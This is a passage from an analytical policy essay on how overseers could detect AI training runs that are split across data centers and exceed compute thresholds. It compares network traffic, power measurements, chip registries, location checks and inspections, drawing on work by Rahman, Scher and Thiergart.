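Other rules depend on a model's total training compute, wherever the chips are. Rahman lists two that are law. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. California's SB 53 requires developers who use more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to publish safety information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. If every token passes through the whole model, the example run uses 3.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days and exceeds both thresholds.

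The two US texts also had a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for models, regardless of location. However, the executive order had a separate interim test for foreign customers renting American cloud computing, which required both 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a large cluster in a single data center. A foreign customer who split a run between two data centers, each too small to meet the cluster requirement, could have fallen outside this test.

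A developer can't avoid a limit on total compute by splitting a run, but the overseer has to learn the total, usually from the developer. Under a rule on clusters, the overseer can inspect the hardware before training starts. Scher and colleagues use both kinds of rule in their treaty. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, above which a run would require approval, and two years to reach the banned 10<sup>24</sup>. Small clusters training together could reach the banned level sooner, so the treaty's definition of a cluster is meant to include clusters that do this.

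Under a rule based on total compute, traffic between sites is evidence that the overseer should add the sites' compute together, but it is not evidence of how large the total is.

### What other evidence leaves open

An overseer can sometimes rule out a violation without looking at traffic. Suppose a complete chip registry shows that an operator has 10,000 H100s. Even at half their peak speed for one-byte arithmetic, they could perform only about 8.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days, so no arrangement of sites would let the operator pass 10<sup>26</sup> in that time. If the operator has 100,000 chips, the overseer needs to know whether they are training one model or several.

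Most other evidence leaves this question open.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open about a multi-site run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry | how many chips an operator has | whether chips at different sites work together |
| Location checks | whether chips are still at the declared site | whether chips at different sites work together |
| Satellite images | where large sites are and how big they are | what the chips are doing |
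| Power measurements | how busy a site is, and perhaps the rhythm of its work | whether another site shares the work |
| Purchase records | orders for chips, fiber and network equipment | how the operator uses them |
| Inspections | what is in a building and its records | what happens at sites nobody visits |
| Whistleblowers | what a run is for and which sites take part | everything, if nobody comes forward |

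A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. An answer within a millisecond puts the chip no more than about 100 kilometers away. The chip signs its answer with a secret key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that someone who extracted the key could fake the location. Chips in use today also lack the necessary security features, so location checks would at first cover only new hardware.

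Satellite images and power records work best for large sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. For hidden sites, purchase records are more promising. Rahman compares a developer who splits up its purchases to someone who splits up bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit, which money-laundering investigators already know how to detect. A state that makes its own chips or smuggles them in would leave fewer such records.

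Traffic can also help inspectors decide which sites to visit. Rahman points out that a run using a method like Decoupled DiLoCo can continue after losing a site, and therefore recommends coordinated inspections of all suspected sites. Flow records or carriers' records could help identify those sites. An inspector or whistleblower could then establish the run's total compute or whether the developer has a licence.

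### Two campuses that rise and fall together

Suppose two known campuses have 50,000 H100s each. For 100 days, each sends the other 2 TB every 10 seconds. Meters at both campuses show power use falling by 10 megawatts during each exchange and rising afterwards. Nobody appears to have published a test of matching traffic and power this way, so any conclusions from the match rest on how synchronous training works. They also require meters that take several readings per training step. Ordinary billing meters are too slow, and satellites can't provide such readings.

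| Claim | Support from traffic alone | Support from traffic, power and a chip registry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sites exchange a lot of data | conclusive | conclusive |
| The exchange looks like training | fairly strong | strong |
| The exchange belongs to one run | moderate | strong for any one day, weaker for the whole 100 days |
| The run exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | almost none | likely, if it really is one run |
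| The run breaks a rule | none | none |

A drop in power draw during each transfer strengthens the case for training, because a backup or dataset copy wouldn't make tens of thousands of chips pause. A scientific simulation might, but that would be an unusual use of two AI campuses.

The timing is good evidence that the campuses are working on the same job. If they were training separate models with steps of, say, 10 and 10.01 seconds, the dips would drift out of alignment and back in less than three hours. If the dips stay aligned for days, something must be keeping the campuses synchronized. An operator could be running separate jobs on a common schedule, but it is hard to see why one would synchronize them every 10 seconds.

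The size of the dips also narrows the estimate of total compute. An H100 draws at most about 700 watts, so a 10-megawatt dip requires at least 14,000 chips at each campus to pause together, or somewhat fewer because cooling and power supplies also use less power. Running at 30% of peak speed for 100 days, 28,000 chips across the two campuses would perform about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with two-byte arithmetic, and all 100,000 would perform about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> with one-byte arithmetic. The highest estimate is about 7 times the lowest, compared with almost 1,300 times for traffic alone. Most of this range is above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but the estimate assumes a single long run rather than a series of short ones.

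If the operator used low-communication training, power use would sometimes be better evidence than traffic. With plain DiLoCo, the chips at both campuses would stop for almost a minute every 17 and a half minutes to wait for the exchange. Those pauses could be obvious on a power meter even if other traffic hid the bursts on the link. With Streaming DiLoCo the chips don't need to stop, and with Decoupled DiLoCo each campus works at its own pace. Power use at each campus might still rise and fall with its local steps, but the two patterns needn't match, so a mismatch wouldn't show that the campuses were working separately. Operators can also smooth their power use with batteries, and they have an innocent reason to do so because sudden changes in load strain the grid.

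A second type of evidence can greatly reduce false alarms. In the earlier example with 1,000 busy links, a traffic classifier flagged 4.5 prohibited runs and about 20 links that carried no prohibited run. Suppose a power check confirms 80% of the flagged prohibited runs and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. That would leave 3.6 prohibited runs and one false alarm, so 78% of the remaining alarms would be correct, up from 18%. These error rates are invented, and they assume that whatever causes errors in the traffic classifier rarely causes errors in the power check.

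The improvement nearly disappears when permitted runs are common. If 40 of the links carried permitted multi-site runs, the power check would confirm most of those runs too. The share of alarms that came from a prohibited run would rise only from about one in thirteen to one in nine.

### How much weight to give traffic

Verification specialists mostly rely on other evidence. Scher and Thiergart would track chips and their supply chain rather than count on finding secret data centers, because such sites may be hard to find and distributed training allows many data centers to act as one. They also argue that chips are closer to the activity an agreement would regulate, and that the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. They would still monitor data centers, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

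For chips at known sites, they favour "compute accounting", in which the operator records what its chips do and the overseer checks enough of the record to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. This works even if a prohibited run spans many sites, provided the overseer knows about all the chips. Scher and Thiergart think identifying what chips are doing from power use is probably difficult when a state is trying to deceive the overseer, though it could become feasible if the operator temporarily shared its code. The matched power swings would therefore be much better evidence against a careless operator than against a determined one.

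*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one of these, fully implemented, could in principle verify compliance, with the others as backup. Satellite images are only a supplement. The network taps would check the data that chips exchange against declared work, not count bytes. Covert observation of traffic between sites would fall under national intelligence. The staff-based layers could offer some assurance soon, but a state could probably get around the technical ones until much more research is done.

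Rahman is the most doubtful about traffic and rates several measures against a developer that spreads training over many small, unregistered sites:

| Measure | Effect against companies and other non-state developers | Effect against states | Burden on everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | very low | very low | medium |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | high | low | extreme |
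| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium | low |
| Whistleblower programs | high | low | very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | medium | medium | low |
| Inspections at short notice | medium | medium | low |

Rahman recommends the last four. Bandwidth caps would have to slow ordinary household connections too. Traffic monitoring rates poorly because encryption hides the contents, the volume can be small enough for a household connection, and a developer could disguise the pattern without slowing the training. Rahman says further research might find a way to detect such runs. Scher and colleagues' treaty text already includes the memory limit.

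The ratings are Rahman's judgments, not test results. They draw on a computer model of how well distributed training would work, which suggests that a determined developer with enough money could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using sites too small for any registration rule to cover. The model doesn't simulate an overseer trying to detect the traffic. Its main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, which Rahman extrapolates to models up to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many replicas. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

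Rahman, Scher and Thiergart all wrote these works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between separate groups would be. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, written mostly by researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, also has no separate layer for traffic metadata.

Rahman's ratings are less applicable to a few large, known campuses. An overseer of two known campuses doesn't have to find them among millions of internet customers, and ordinary training split between them would send more than a terabit per second over the link. A rating of "very low" would be much too pessimistic for traffic measurements there.

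But internet providers can rarely measure such a link, and the operator could also switch to low-communication training. The reply therefore supports measuring traffic at known campuses with the operator's agreement, but not monitoring by outside carriers.

A chip registry could make such measurements easier to arrange. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues includes a register that would list the number, location and connections of chips and be updated at least every 90 days. If operators had to include the links between campuses, the overseer would know where to put its meters, and inspectors could treat any unregistered link as a violation without having to work out what it carried.
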